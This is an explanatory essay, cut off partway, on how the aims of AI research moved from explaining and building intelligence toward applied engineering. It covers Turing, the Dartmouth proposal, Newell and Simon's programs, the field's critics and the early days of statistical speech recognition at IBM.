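# From understanding intelligence to applied engineering: how the aims of artificial intelligence research changed

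## What the founders of AI set out to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines and programs to do things that people use intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, holding a conversation or recognising a face. It took its name from a research proposal that four American scientists wrote in 1955. The field's founders said they wanted to understand intelligence and to build machines that have it. Most later work has been judged by whether a system does something useful, and researchers disagree about how to interpret this. Some think the field dropped its main question. Others think engineering was the right way to make progress, or that the two aims never belonged to one science. A more recent group thinks the science is coming back, now that people have begun to study the trained systems.

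All of these camps appeal to the founders, who agreed with one another less than the appeals suggest.

### Turing's replacement question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) raised the question "Can machines think?" but almost at once replaced it with a game. He objected that defining "machine" and "think" by ordinary usage would mean settling the matter by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator sends questions to a man and a woman in another room and reads their typed answers to work out which is the man. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help, though the man can copy anything she writes to prove who she is. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

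In Turing's test, only the typed answers count. A machine could pass by any method, so passing would not show how people think. Turing wanted a question clear enough to investigate, and he also wanted to change minds. His friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, remembered the paper as "propaganda" more than philosophy, according to the introduction to a reprint, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)*. Turing had tried out a restricted form of the test in an earlier paper, "Intelligent Machinery", as Copeland (2004) points out in *The Essential Turing*.

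Turing's standard was much stricter than some others of the time. In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes the computing enthusiast Edmund Berkeley, who considered any machine a thinking machine if it handled information and flexibly controlled its own sequence of operations. Berkeley's readers could build one at home from switching relays, two light bulbs and a pair of paper-tape readers. The founders of AI narrowed the definition, counting as thought only the activities that people could do and that nobody yet knew how to program. Haigh notes the awkward consequence that the field of AI shrinks every time ordinary programming methods improve.

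### The Dartmouth proposal

On August 31, 1955, John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and three colleagues proposed a summer of joint research. The others were Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the mathematical theory of information. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support ten men for two months, at an estimated cost of $13,500.

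"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) was based on a conjecture, that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" exactly enough to program a machine to simulate it. An exact description of how people learn would be both a scientific result and a blueprint for a programmer. Anyone who believed the conjecture therefore had little reason to choose between understanding intelligence and building it, since the same work would achieve both. But while a good enough description of human learning would yield a machine that learns, a machine that learns may work quite differently from people, and then it would not explain how they learn.

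The proposal lists seven problems:

1. *Automatic computers.* Existing machines might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but the larger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.
2. *Language.* Perhaps much of human thought consists of manipulating words under rules of reasoning and of conjecture.
3. *Neuron nets.* How should one arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts?
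4. *The size of a calculation.* Trying every possible answer in turn will solve any problem whose answers a machine can check, but the method is hopelessly inefficient, and ruling it out requires a measure of efficiency.
5. *Self-improvement.*
6. *Abstractions*, including how a machine might form them from sensory data.
7. *Randomness and creativity*, on the guess that creative thinking differs from competent thinking by a controlled dose of chance.

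Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, matches most of these problems to later specialities. For instance, language became natural language processing, and neuron nets together with self-improvement became machine learning. Some of the matches are loose. The fourth problem, which he assigns to automated reasoning, reads more like an early sketch of complexity theory. Still, the list covers a lot of what came afterwards. McCarthy and his colleagues proposed no applications to the foundation, such as a translation service, a medical adviser or a better factory.

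Each of the four then wrote a page or more about his own plans, and here they begin to come apart.

Shannon wanted to apply information theory to computers and to models of the brain, starting with the problem of how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. He also proposed to study brain models together with their environments, and in discussing this he wrote about "a machine or animal". He planned to start with simple environments and gradually work up to harder ones, although most discussions of machine intelligence started with advanced tasks such as chess or theorem-proving.

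Minsky wanted a machine that would learn by trial and error, then move beyond it. The machine would build an internal model of its environment by forming abstractions from what it sensed and relating them to the changes its actions caused. It could then test a solution in the model before trying it in the world, and its behaviour would look rather imaginative. He hoped to have a design close to the programming stage by the summer of 1956.

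McCarthy's subject was the relation of language to intelligence. English lets a speaker form conjectures and refer to his own progress on a problem, but no existing formal language could. McCarthy hoped to construct one that could, and to use it to program a machine to learn games and other tasks.

Rochester's statement is the most revealing of the four because he changes course partway through. He asked how a machine could show originality and saw two reasonable approaches. One was to find out how the brain does it and copy that. The other was to pick a class of real problems that require originality and look for a program that solves them. He had spent most of his effort on the brain, using IBM's computers to simulate nets of neurons and test a theory of how the brain forms concepts. He learned something about neurons from the simulations but not how to solve problems, because too many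 of the links between neurons and problem-solving were unknown. He wrote that he would next try to program a solution to a limited class of problems. For practical reasons, one of the founders had thus moved from explaining the brain to building programs before the field held its first meeting.

The meeting, in the summer of 1956, was a bit of a disappointment. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, which he says he wrote from memory without checking documents, McCarthy (1987) recalled that the foundation paid half of what the group had asked for and that almost everyone came for short, partly separate visits. "There was no real joint work," he wrote; people mostly went on with what they had been doing. He thought the name had mattered more. Shannon had insisted on a modest title for an earlier collection of papers, many of which then struck McCarthy as pedestrian, so McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence"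 for the summer project to state the long-term goal openly. A mailing list sent out after the summer defined that goal as getting a machine to act in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". This definition is close to Turing's standard and requires less than the conjecture did, because it leaves out the exact description of human intelligence.

### Programs as theories of thought

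Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth with a working program, the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. Newell worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. They had written the program with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at RAND. They declined the name "artificial intelligence" and for some years continued to call their subject "complex information processing". *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) presented the Logic Theorist to psychologists as a theory of how people solve problems.

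They held that the right way to describe a stretch of problem-solving is to write a program, meaning a set of memories that contain symbols, some elementary operations on those symbols, and exact rules for combining the operations. To explain a piece of behaviour is to give a program that produces it. They didn't compare circuits with nerve cells. On their account, a program describes a person roughly as a differential equation describes an electrical circuit, and psychologists could in principle have written such programs even if computers had never existed.

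The Logic Theorist works backward from the statement it has to prove. Suppose that statement is "p implies p". The program first looks for a known theorem that it can turn into this statement by substituting symbols, and finds none. It then looks for a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", which would leave only A to prove. It finds one, but A is just "p", which can't be proved. Later it tries chaining: it has "p implies (p or p)" in memory, so it needs only "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom.

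Newell and colleagues gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the standard treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. They then wiped the proved theorems from its memory and gave it one of the later ones, Theorem 2.12, which it had proved in about ten seconds when all the earlier theorems were available. This time it failed, but when they put back a single useful theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. People are also helped by hints and affected by the order in which they meet problems. Newell and colleagues found other similarities, including what psychologists call "set", a readiness to respond in one particular way that can blind a person to alternatives.

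Newell, Shaw and Simon conceded several weaknesses in the Logic Theorist as evidence about human thinking. They had built the program to prove theorems, chosen its elementary operations for convenience, and never fitted it to human data. Their comparison with people was qualitative, because the existing data allowed nothing finer. The evidence they ranked first was that the program worked. They knew the standard objection, that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process", and answered that a mechanism that can do the job is strongly supported when no rival theory specifies one that can. The only alternative they could describe, an exhaustive search, would have taken hundreds or thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes.

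That answer did not last long. By 1960 the logician Hao Wang had a theorem-proving program that used results from mathematical logic and performed much better, as Newell (1983) acknowledged in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*. When two very different programs can both prove theorems, their success can't show which one resembles a person, so the evidence has to come from their intermediate steps.

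### A problem worked by means-ends analysis

Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), produced that kind of evidence. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, dated December 30, 1958, calls the program general because its method did not depend on any one subject. In this method, called means-ends analysis, the program compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, finds a rule that reduces differences of that kind, and applies it. If the rule can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new goal, which the program treats in the same way.

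In one example, the program has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using only the permitted rules of logic.

| Current expression | Difference from the target | Rule that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| R and (not-P implies Q) | The two halves stand in the wrong order | "A and B" may become "B and A" |
| (not-P implies Q) and R | The left half has "implies" where the target has "or" | "A implies B" may become "not-A or B" |
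| (P or Q) and R | P and Q stand in the wrong order | "A or B" may become "B or A" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

(In the second row the rule gives "not-not-P or Q", and the two negatives cancel.)

A person might do this in three steps. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a summary of the program, reproduces the end of a trace that reaches the same result. The trace runs to sixteen numbered goals because GPS records every goal it sets as well as every change it makes. For the last rewrite, goal 12 is to transform "(P or Q) and R" into the target. Goal 13 is to reduce the difference between the two left-hand sides, goal 14 is to apply the reordering rule, and goal 15 is to check that the expression fits that rule. The program then produces the new line and, at goal 16, finds that it is identical to the target.

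Newell and Simon compared this record of the program's goals with human speech. They gave a student the same kind of problem and the same rules, asked for a running commentary during the work, and checked the transcript against the program's trace. If the student mentions wanting to swap the two sides, the trace should show a goal of reducing a difference in order. If the student tries a rule and drops it, the program should do the same at about the same point. Where the two differ, the program is wrong as a theory of that student, even if it reaches the right answer. Newell and colleagues had already argued that thinking aloud is behaviour like any other and differs from asking people to theorise about their own minds, though the underlying processes still have to be inferred from it. The experimenters can inspect the program's processes directly.

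In *GPS: A Program that Simulates Human Thought* (1961), Newell and Simon used "simulates" in a definite sense. They had defined simulation in *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* (1958), a Social Science Research Council report on a summer school for psychologists and sociologists, as getting a computer to take "the same inputs and to produce approximately the same symbolic outputs" as a person in a laboratory. This standard is much more demanding than Turing's, because the outputs include the intermediate steps. It is less clear how close the match must be, and if "approximately" is read loosely enough, nearly any program that solves problems by setting subgoals would qualify.

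GPS did less well outside the puzzles that suited it. Haigh, in his column for Communications of the ACM, judges that techniques that had worked startlingly well on textbook logic disappointed once Newell and Simon extended them. According to Simon's memoir *Allen Newell* (National Academy of Sciences, 2024), Newell turned more and more to the limitations that kept these early programs from growing into "a wholly general theory of the mind", and he was still addressing those limitations in his last book, in 1990.

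### Four aims under one name

The founders pursued at least four purposes without clearly separating them, and each leads to a different way of judging the Logic Theorist. The first was *explaining minds*, which means finding out how human and animal thinking works by using programs as theories of it. A researcher with this aim would check whether students get stuck where the program does. The second was a *general theory of intelligence*, with principles that hold for any intelligent system, whether animal, human or machine. A researcher looking for such a theory would ask whether every good problem-solver has to search selectively. The third was *building intelligence*, which means making a machine with broad intellectual abilities, whether or not it works as people do. By this standard, the Logic Theorist falls short because it does only logic. The fourth was *applied engineering*, where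 people judge a system by how well it does a useful task and don't require it to explain anything. An applied engineer would ask whether any logician has a use for the program.

Newell and Simon stressed explaining minds. Minsky leaned towards general theory and continued to do so. When he and his colleague Seymour Papert applied for funding in 1970 from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* described their goals as "all bound together by the search for principles of intelligent behavior", though it also promised practical applications. Shannon's plan for matched brains and environments also belongs with general theory. McCarthy put building intelligent machines first and planned to do it through a formal account of language and knowledge. By 1974 he was defending a science of intelligence separate from psychology.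 Rochester began with the brain and moved to building. Turing is harder to place, but his test fits building best.

None of the founders put applied engineering first. Newell later wrote that the goal of mechanising intelligence united the early groups and set them apart from most of computer science, which aimed to perform tasks in the service of mankind. He called himself a partisan as well as a participant, and his account suits his side of the argument, but it agrees with the texts of the 1950s.

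In the same essay, Newell recalled that the field divided over method from 1955 on. Some researchers wanted to make machines intelligent by simulating people, and others by analysing the task as an engineer would. The second group liked to point out that nobody builds an aeroplane by imitating the flight of birds. Hardly anyone changed sides. Even among those who favoured simulation, most treated people as a source of good ideas and thought casual observation and introspection were enough. Only a few looked at experimental data. If Newell is right, explaining minds, in the strict sense of testing programs against people, was a minority pursuit from the beginning.

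### What counts as success

The words "science" and "engineering" cause a lot of confusion in this debate, which is easiest to clear up by asking when each succeeds. Science succeeds when it correctly explains why something happens and predicts cases that weren't used to construct the explanation, while engineering succeeds when the thing it builds works reliably and cheaply enough for its purpose. A program that makes the same mistakes as a tired student could therefore be excellent psychology but a very poor product. Wang's theorem-prover was better engineering than the Logic Theorist, but AI researchers replied, in effect, that they wanted to find out how people would solve such problems.

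Newell's own example was computer vision, where he saw researchers dividing into two groups in the early 1980s. Some studied the environment to discover what anyone or anything could infer from the light that reaches an eye, which he counted as science. Others built experimental vision systems and analysed the resulting data, which he counted as engineering. Newell thought both were legitimate, and the disagreement was over which should get most of the effort.

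Failure also counts differently under the two standards. A bridge that collapses has failed at its purpose, even if engineers learn from it, whereas a failed prediction can be a scientist's most useful result. In 2006 Minsky complained, in remarks that Correa da Silva quotes, that AI could not become a science until researchers published their failures along with their successes.

Building intelligence resembles engineering in that success depends on performance, but a machine with broad intellectual abilities needn't be useful to anybody, and the founders pursued it as research. So the claim that AI "turned into engineering" can mean that researchers stopped caring how minds work and cared only about what machines can do, or that they also stopped caring about broad abilities and settled for useful ones. Rochester had taken a step toward the first change by 1955. The second change has different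 causes, and evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

### A short chronology

Symbolic AI, in which programs reason by manipulating symbols under explicit rules, led the field from the late 1950s to the 1980s. Expert systems, a form of symbolic AI that emerged in the mid-1970s, apply rules collected from human specialists in one narrow domain, such as a branch of medicine. Neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units and learn the strengths of their connections from data, had been prominent in the 1950s and early 1960s, but researchers cited them far less often than symbolic work during the 1970s and 1980s. From the 1990s, machine learning, which fits a program's behaviour to data instead of relying on hand-written rules, gradually became the dominant approach. A neural network's victory in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest made neural networks prominent again.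 Large language models followed from about 2018. They are very large neural networks that developers train mainly to predict text and then train further to carry out tasks. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have been what most people mean by AI.

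## The case that the field abandoned its main question

Most critics who say AI gave up its founding aims have worked in the field, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who signed the Dartmouth proposal. They made two complaints, which are easily confused but have fared very differently since. One is that the field stopped explaining minds, and the other is that it stopped trying to build machines with broad intelligence.

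### McCarthy and the missing mechanism

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey" by James Lighthill, a Cambridge hydrodynamicist who said he was new to the field. Lighthill recognised two kinds of research with a clear purpose, automation and the study of the central nervous system. He put the rest in a middle category of robot-building, which he thought worthwhile only so far as it helped the other two. In his 1974 review, McCarthy objected that this scheme left out the field's main scientific work, which he saw as studying information and problem-solving independently of applications and of how animals or people solve problems. He argued, for example, that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer.

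He gave an example of what researchers could learn from such work. The first chess programmers assumed that a program's skill depended mostly on its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. Experiments showed that the rules for choosing which moves to examine mattered more. Programs usually blundered because they had never examined the right line of play, and only rarely because they had scored a position wrongly.

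After defending AI against Lighthill, McCarthy conceded that the field had partly deserved the attack. The first of several "diseases" he named was "look ma, no hands", in which someone programs a computer to do something no computer has done before, then writes a paper pointing out that the computer did it. The paper doesn't identify any intellectual mechanism and often gives no coherent account of how the program works. His example was a newsletter for AI researchers that printed the scores of games from a computer chess tournament as if the programs were human players whose inner workings nobody could inspect. McCarthy wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what class of positions had defeated it, and how a future program might recognise that class.

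McCarthy wanted a general theory of intelligence, so a chess paper could have satisfied him without studying human subjects. He didn't object to narrow domains as long as researchers used them to learn about mechanisms. His overall verdict was fairly mild, that AI had been "only moderately successful", with solid progress faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences.

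### Specialists without common sense

The complaint about breadth grew stronger with expert systems. McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) granted that their performance was often very impressive, but called them "brittle" because hardly any had the common sense that almost every human has. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It had rules about bacteria and drugs but no knowledge of what a patient or death was. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before.

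In 1991 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the broader accusation that nobody talked any more about reproducing the full range of human intelligence. Instead he saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems", in a passage that Haigh quotes in *Between the Booms*, a later column for Communications of the ACM. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* reproduces his argument that the retreat would fail. Researchers who still dreamed of human-level intelligence hoped that the pieces would one day fit together. Brooks answered that nobody understood such intelligence well enough to divide it into the right pieces. If the division between vision and planning is wrong, researchers in both areas can succeed completely and still be unable to combine their programs into a mind.

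So Brooks wanted to start with whole creatures, however simple. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, describes how Brooks built his robot Allen in layers. The first layer kept the robot from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. Allen had no central model of the world. Brooks joked that internal representations had become a central topic in AI only because they gave researchers "an interface between otherwise isolated modules and conference papers".

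The diagnosis is better than the remedy. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but pointed out that an operating system or a database is also a real environment, and a much cheaper one to experiment in. Brooks's approach also ended up in a specialised product, the robot vacuum cleaner. Haigh notes that by the early 2000s a company founded by Brooks and his students had put millions of them in people's homes.

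In *Eye on the Prize*, Nils Nilsson (1995) of Stanford University gave a similar but more hopeful account. He described a major shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which are highly competent in one limited area. He had worked on both kinds of system, directing work on Shakey, an early mobile robot, and helping to develop an expert system for mineral prospecting. He predicted that the field was about to return to general programs, and that these would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

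Minsky didn't think the turn had come. In about 1997 he told an interviewer that AI had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", as Brian Hayes reports in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Minsky's theory was that people are resourceful because they have many ways to tackle any one problem. Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)* describes a 1993 visit during which he gave the example of someone whose television fails. The person first treats this as a physical problem and checks the plug. If that doesn't help, it becomes a social problem of finding a repairman who is quick and cheap. Minsky said he couldn't get this lesson across to AI researchers, who kept looking for the one best method.

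In his slides for a 2008 talk, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, he added that no program could tell a dog from a cat or answer questions that four-year-olds can. He blamed the incentives. He thought AI researchers conceal limitations to keep their investors, whereas a physicist can win a Nobel Prize for recognising a theory's deficiencies.

### The revival of the 2000s

By then several groups were trying to restart the original project. In a 2002 article reprinted in service-science.info's *Cognitive Systems*, Ron Brachman and Zachary Lemnios of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called for systems that "know what they're doing". In the same period Minsky and like-minded researchers spent two days on the Caribbean island of St. Thomas planning a machine with common sense. They settled on a simulated world in which a few characters would play with blocks, help one another and talk about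 what they were doing. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and AI researcher, later devised scenes of increasing difficulty for such a machine. In an early scene, a character climbs a ladder to fetch a box. In a harder one, someone asks the character why it is climbing, and "to get the box" is a good answer, while "to increase my height above the floor" is true but a bad answer. Some at the meeting would have preferred to start from a useful application, such as a search engine. Ben Kuipers, an AI researcher, warned that earlier projects had gone wrong this way, because somebody found a set of tricks that worked well enough and general progress stopped.

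Nilsson returned to the subject in 2005 and proposed an "employment test" for measuring progress. He reasoned that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do, so progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, quotes the test. Nilsson's lecture slides give sample jobs, including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

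The test is demanding, but it is a slightly odd choice for someone who thought the field had gone astray, because it measures intelligence by paid work, as an applied engineer might. A thousand separate specialist programs could in principle pass it. Nilsson saw this gap and also asked for a general-purpose system that people could teach to do any of the jobs. Passing the test wouldn't require explaining how minds work either, since a machine could do every job on the list by methods no human brain uses.

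In *Routes to the Summit*, a talk abstract from about the same time, Nilsson compared the field to an expedition up an unclimbed mountain. Some climbers gave up early and said it was nobler to help people along the route. The rest improved their equipment, which worked so well that more of them left for "green valleys" in biology, business and defence. In this account, success drew researchers away at least as much as failure did.

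Others gave the old ambition a new name. Wang, in *Artificial Intelligence: What It Is, and What It Should Be* (2006), argued that mainstream AI worked on domain-specific problems when it should be building general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. In May 2006 Ben Goertzel and Bruce Klein organised a workshop on "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) that brought together academics and futurists. Goertzel disliked the phrase "human-level" because he thought it set the goal too low. Annual AGI conferences began in 2008. When a group of AGI researchers later met to plan how to reach the goal, they couldn't devise a detailed scale for general intelligence and used Nilsson's instead.

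Researchers from the older laboratories joined in. In *The New Frontier of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Patrick Winston, who had run MIT's AI laboratory before Brooks, and Jacob Beal introduced four papers that shared the goals of "human-like breadth, flexibility, and resilience". Human-level intelligence had been the whole subject in 1956. Winston and Beal could now present it as a new frontier and fit it into a special issue of a magazine, which is evidence for the critics. In December 2009 HPCwire's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence* reported that some of the field's pioneers and younger colleagues were planning a "do-over" of the entire idea.

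### Langley's diagnosis

Pat Langley made the fullest case that the field had abandoned its main question. He researches machine learning and cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs meant to support all of a mind's abilities, from memory to planning. In his 2012 essay *The Cognitive Systems Paradigm*, he wrote that early AI researchers wanted to understand and reproduce the full range of human intelligent behaviour. He argued that the field broke into subdisciplines with far more limited aims in the 1980s and 1990s, and that most recent work had produced "impressive but narrow idiot savants". A mailing-list post by Di Maio (2021) reproduces the passage. Langley ranked understanding the mind alongside understanding the universe, matter and life. Because mainstream AI researchers had largely dropped that goal, he proposed that those who still held it call their work "cognitive systems",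 a phrase he took from Brachman and Lemnios.

He had explained the causes a year earlier at a symposium. EIS's *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2011), from a research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, lists four:

- Faster computers with more storage let "dumb methods" work on limited problems, which distracts people from general intelligence.
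- Numerical scores push researchers toward small improvements on well-established problems.
- Researchers suffer from "theorem envy". McCarthy had named much the same disease in 1974, when he complained of people who would work only on theories they could already express mathematically.
- Narrow problems had brought commercial success.

Langley wanted research to return to high-level cognition, such as reasoning in several steps, and to structured representations, which record how things relate to one another. He also wanted researchers to build whole systems instead of components, to take ideas from human cognition, and to explore without having to beat a previous score. Nirenburg and Clark (2017), in *Editorial Introduction to the Special Articles in the Winter Issue*, add to this list an interest in heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work but aren't guaranteed to.

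Including structured representation in this list prejudges whether the field abandoned its main question. Unlike high-level cognition, which is a subject to study, structured representation is a hypothesis about how minds work, and many neural-network researchers rejected it while caring a great deal about minds. David Rumelhart, who published an influential method for training neural networks with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986, worked in psychology, as Haigh points out. Some of the change that Langley saw as abandoning the study of the mind was a rejection of his preferred theory of it.

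The symposium received 50 papers and drew 76 registrants, which the organisers' account in *Reports of the AAAI 2011 Fall Symposia* (2012) cited as a sign of substantial interest. The turnout was healthy for a workshop but represented a very small part of the field.

### Who made which complaint

Müller distinguished the two losses more clearly than most critics. He wrote that since at least the 1980s, a successful "technical AI" had solved certain kinds of problems without claiming to produce complete intelligent agents or add to our understanding of natural intelligence.

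| Critic | What the field had lost | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 1974 | Accounts of the mechanisms behind a program's success | Neither exactly; he wanted a general theory |
| McCarthy, 1984 | Common sense | Building intelligence |
| Brooks, 1991 | Work on complete agents | Building intelligence |
| Nilsson, 1995 and 2005 | General-purpose programs | Building intelligence |
| Minsky, about 1997 and 2008 | Common sense and a variety of methods | Mainly building intelligence |
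| Winston and Beal, 2009 | Breadth, flexibility and resilience (stated as goals to pursue) | Building intelligence |
| Langley, 2011 and 2012 | Understanding of the mind, and breadth | Both |

The best-known critics mostly complained that AI research was too narrow. Only Langley and Müller plainly said that AI had stopped explaining minds. People who quote Minsky's "dumb specialists" as evidence that AI gave up on psychology are citing him for a point that Langley made.

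### What became of the complaint about breadth

While machines were still narrow, the best reply was that people could get results on narrow problems. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had worked on expert systems, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence: What Works and What Doesn't?* (1997) that a field ought to be able to show incremental progress. The history of computer checkers supports this reply. Arthur Samuel's program of the 1950s pursued goals and subgoals and learned from its wins and losses. Chinook, which became world champion by forfeit in 1994, did neither. It searched at least 19 moves deep and could look up the outcome of every position with eight or fewer pieces, about 444 billion in all. Brian Hayes, in American Scientist, was tempted to object that Samuel had wanted to learn about learning, and that Chinook's makers had solved the problem but missed the point. He found this objection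 hard to defend because such brute-force methods had proved useful far beyond games, while copying human thought had so far achieved less.

A much stronger reply today is that general-purpose machines exist. A single large language model can translate, write software, explain a legal clause and plan a journey. The claim that nobody is trying to build general intelligence is no longer true, since the makers of these models openly say they want to build it.

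Later developments have also counted against some of the critics' theories. Langley's first cause of decline was that more computing power let dumb methods succeed on limited problems, but with far more computing power, methods he would have called dumb succeeded on a very wide range of problems. In one of the articles that Nirenburg and Clark introduced in 2017, Marjorie McShane argued that human-level language understanding was out of reach for the dominant approach of processing vast amounts of text with little built-in knowledge. The large language models that appeared the following year took that approach, and they now handle language so well that any defence of her position depends heavily on what "understanding" means. Nilsson's 1995 forecast looks much better, because current models do use calculators, search engines and other specialised programs as tools.

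By his employment test, the work isn't finished. Of the sample jobs on his slides, models can do much of the programmer's and some of the receptionist's, but cleaning rooms and helping a roofer also require a capable robot. Many AI systems also remain narrow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) still classifies search engines, voice assistants and self-driving car software as narrow because they can't do much outside their intended uses. But a field can produce both narrow and general systems, and the critics charged that this one had stopped trying to build general ones.

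### The complaint that survives

The usual answer to the other complaint is that the work of explaining minds carried on under different names. In 1996 Jon Doyle and colleagues still listed cognitive modelling, which replicates features of human thought, as one of ten areas of AI. Even Langley came close to conceding the point in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (2017), which reported forty years of substantial progress toward unified theories of the mind. If Newell was right that few researchers ever tested programs against human data, explaining minds may always have been a small specialism within AI.

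Langley might reply that a specialism most of the field can ignore is not the field's central goal, and he would have a case. The question did not find a secure home outside AI either. Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019) found that cognitive science, the joint study of the mind that AI had helped to found, had also lost sight of its original goals as cognitive psychology came to dominate it.

This complaint still applies to general-purpose models, because their developers train them to perform and rarely check them against the way people think. McCarthy's version arguably applies to them even more strongly. A chess programmer in 1974 who published only the scores had written every rule in the program and could have explained it. The developers of a large language model can report that it passed an examination, but they didn't write the connection strengths that produced the answers and can't explain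 the answers just by inspecting those strengths.

Later critics have said less about breadth and more about understanding. In Edge's *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions in Artificial Intelligence?* (2016), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that enthusiasm for large data sets was bringing anyone closer to knowing how we understand language or reason about the world. Richard Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models mimic people, whereas the problem of intelligence is to understand one's world. He thought the field had built something very capable but was still missing the principles of intelligence. Like McCarthy, he was not asking for models of human psychology.

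## The case that engineering was the way forward

Sutton's complaint is a little surprising, because he also wrote the best-known defence of the kind of research that led to these models. He argued, roughly, that theories of how people think were mostly too simple, and that researchers who built them into programs made quick gains but then stopped making progress. In his account, researchers who cared mainly about performance got further, and eventually came closer to broad intelligence as well. If he is right, Langley and his allies were mourning the loss of something that had held the field back.

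The best example is speech recognition, where one group gave up theories of language almost completely while most of its rivals kept them.

### Speech recognition at IBM

In 1971 ARPA set up a six-year project to get computers to understand speech. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, names Allen Newell as one of the main forces behind it. Most of the teams relied on rules written by hand. Green (2026), in *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, a review of a recent history of the subject, explains that such rules represented linguistic knowledge about how words are formed, how sentences fit together and what they mean. Two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, Jim and Janet Baker, used statistics instead. Jelinek, who was not neutral, thought their system was clearly the best.

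IBM started its own speech recognition group in early 1972. The company worried that computers would soon be fast enough for everything its customers wanted, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing time. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist trained in the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, took over the group that summer. He had also been interested in linguistics. As a doctoral student at MIT he sat in on Noam Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser told him to finish his thesis first. He then chose a job at Cornell because the linguist Charles Hockett hoped to work with him, though by the time Jelinek asked when they could start, Hockett had lost interest and was composing operas.

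IBM lent the group three linguists, who later returned to their own department. Jelinek became notorious for joking that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. He made some amends with the title of his paper *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists* (Jelinek, 2005).

### Choosing the likeliest sentence

Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that has passed through a noisy channel. The speaker has a string of words in mind, W, and the recogniser receives only a sound, A. It should choose the words that are most probable given the sound. Nobody can estimate that probability directly, because almost every stretch of sound is new, but a basic theorem of probability, Bayes's rule, splits it into parts:

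P(W given A) = P(A given W) × P(W) ÷ P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate sentence, so the program can leave it out and look for the W with the largest P(W) × P(A given W).

P(A given W) is the chance that someone who says the words W will produce the sound A. The IBM system cut a recording into hundredths of a second and labelled each slice as one of 200 kinds of sound. A pronouncing dictionary turned each word into a series of basic speech sounds. The system represented each basic sound with a *hidden Markov model*, a chain of states with one set of probabilities for moving from each state to the next and another for producing each kind of sound along the way. The states are called hidden because an observer gets only the sounds. The group fitted the probabilities to recordings of people reading aloud.

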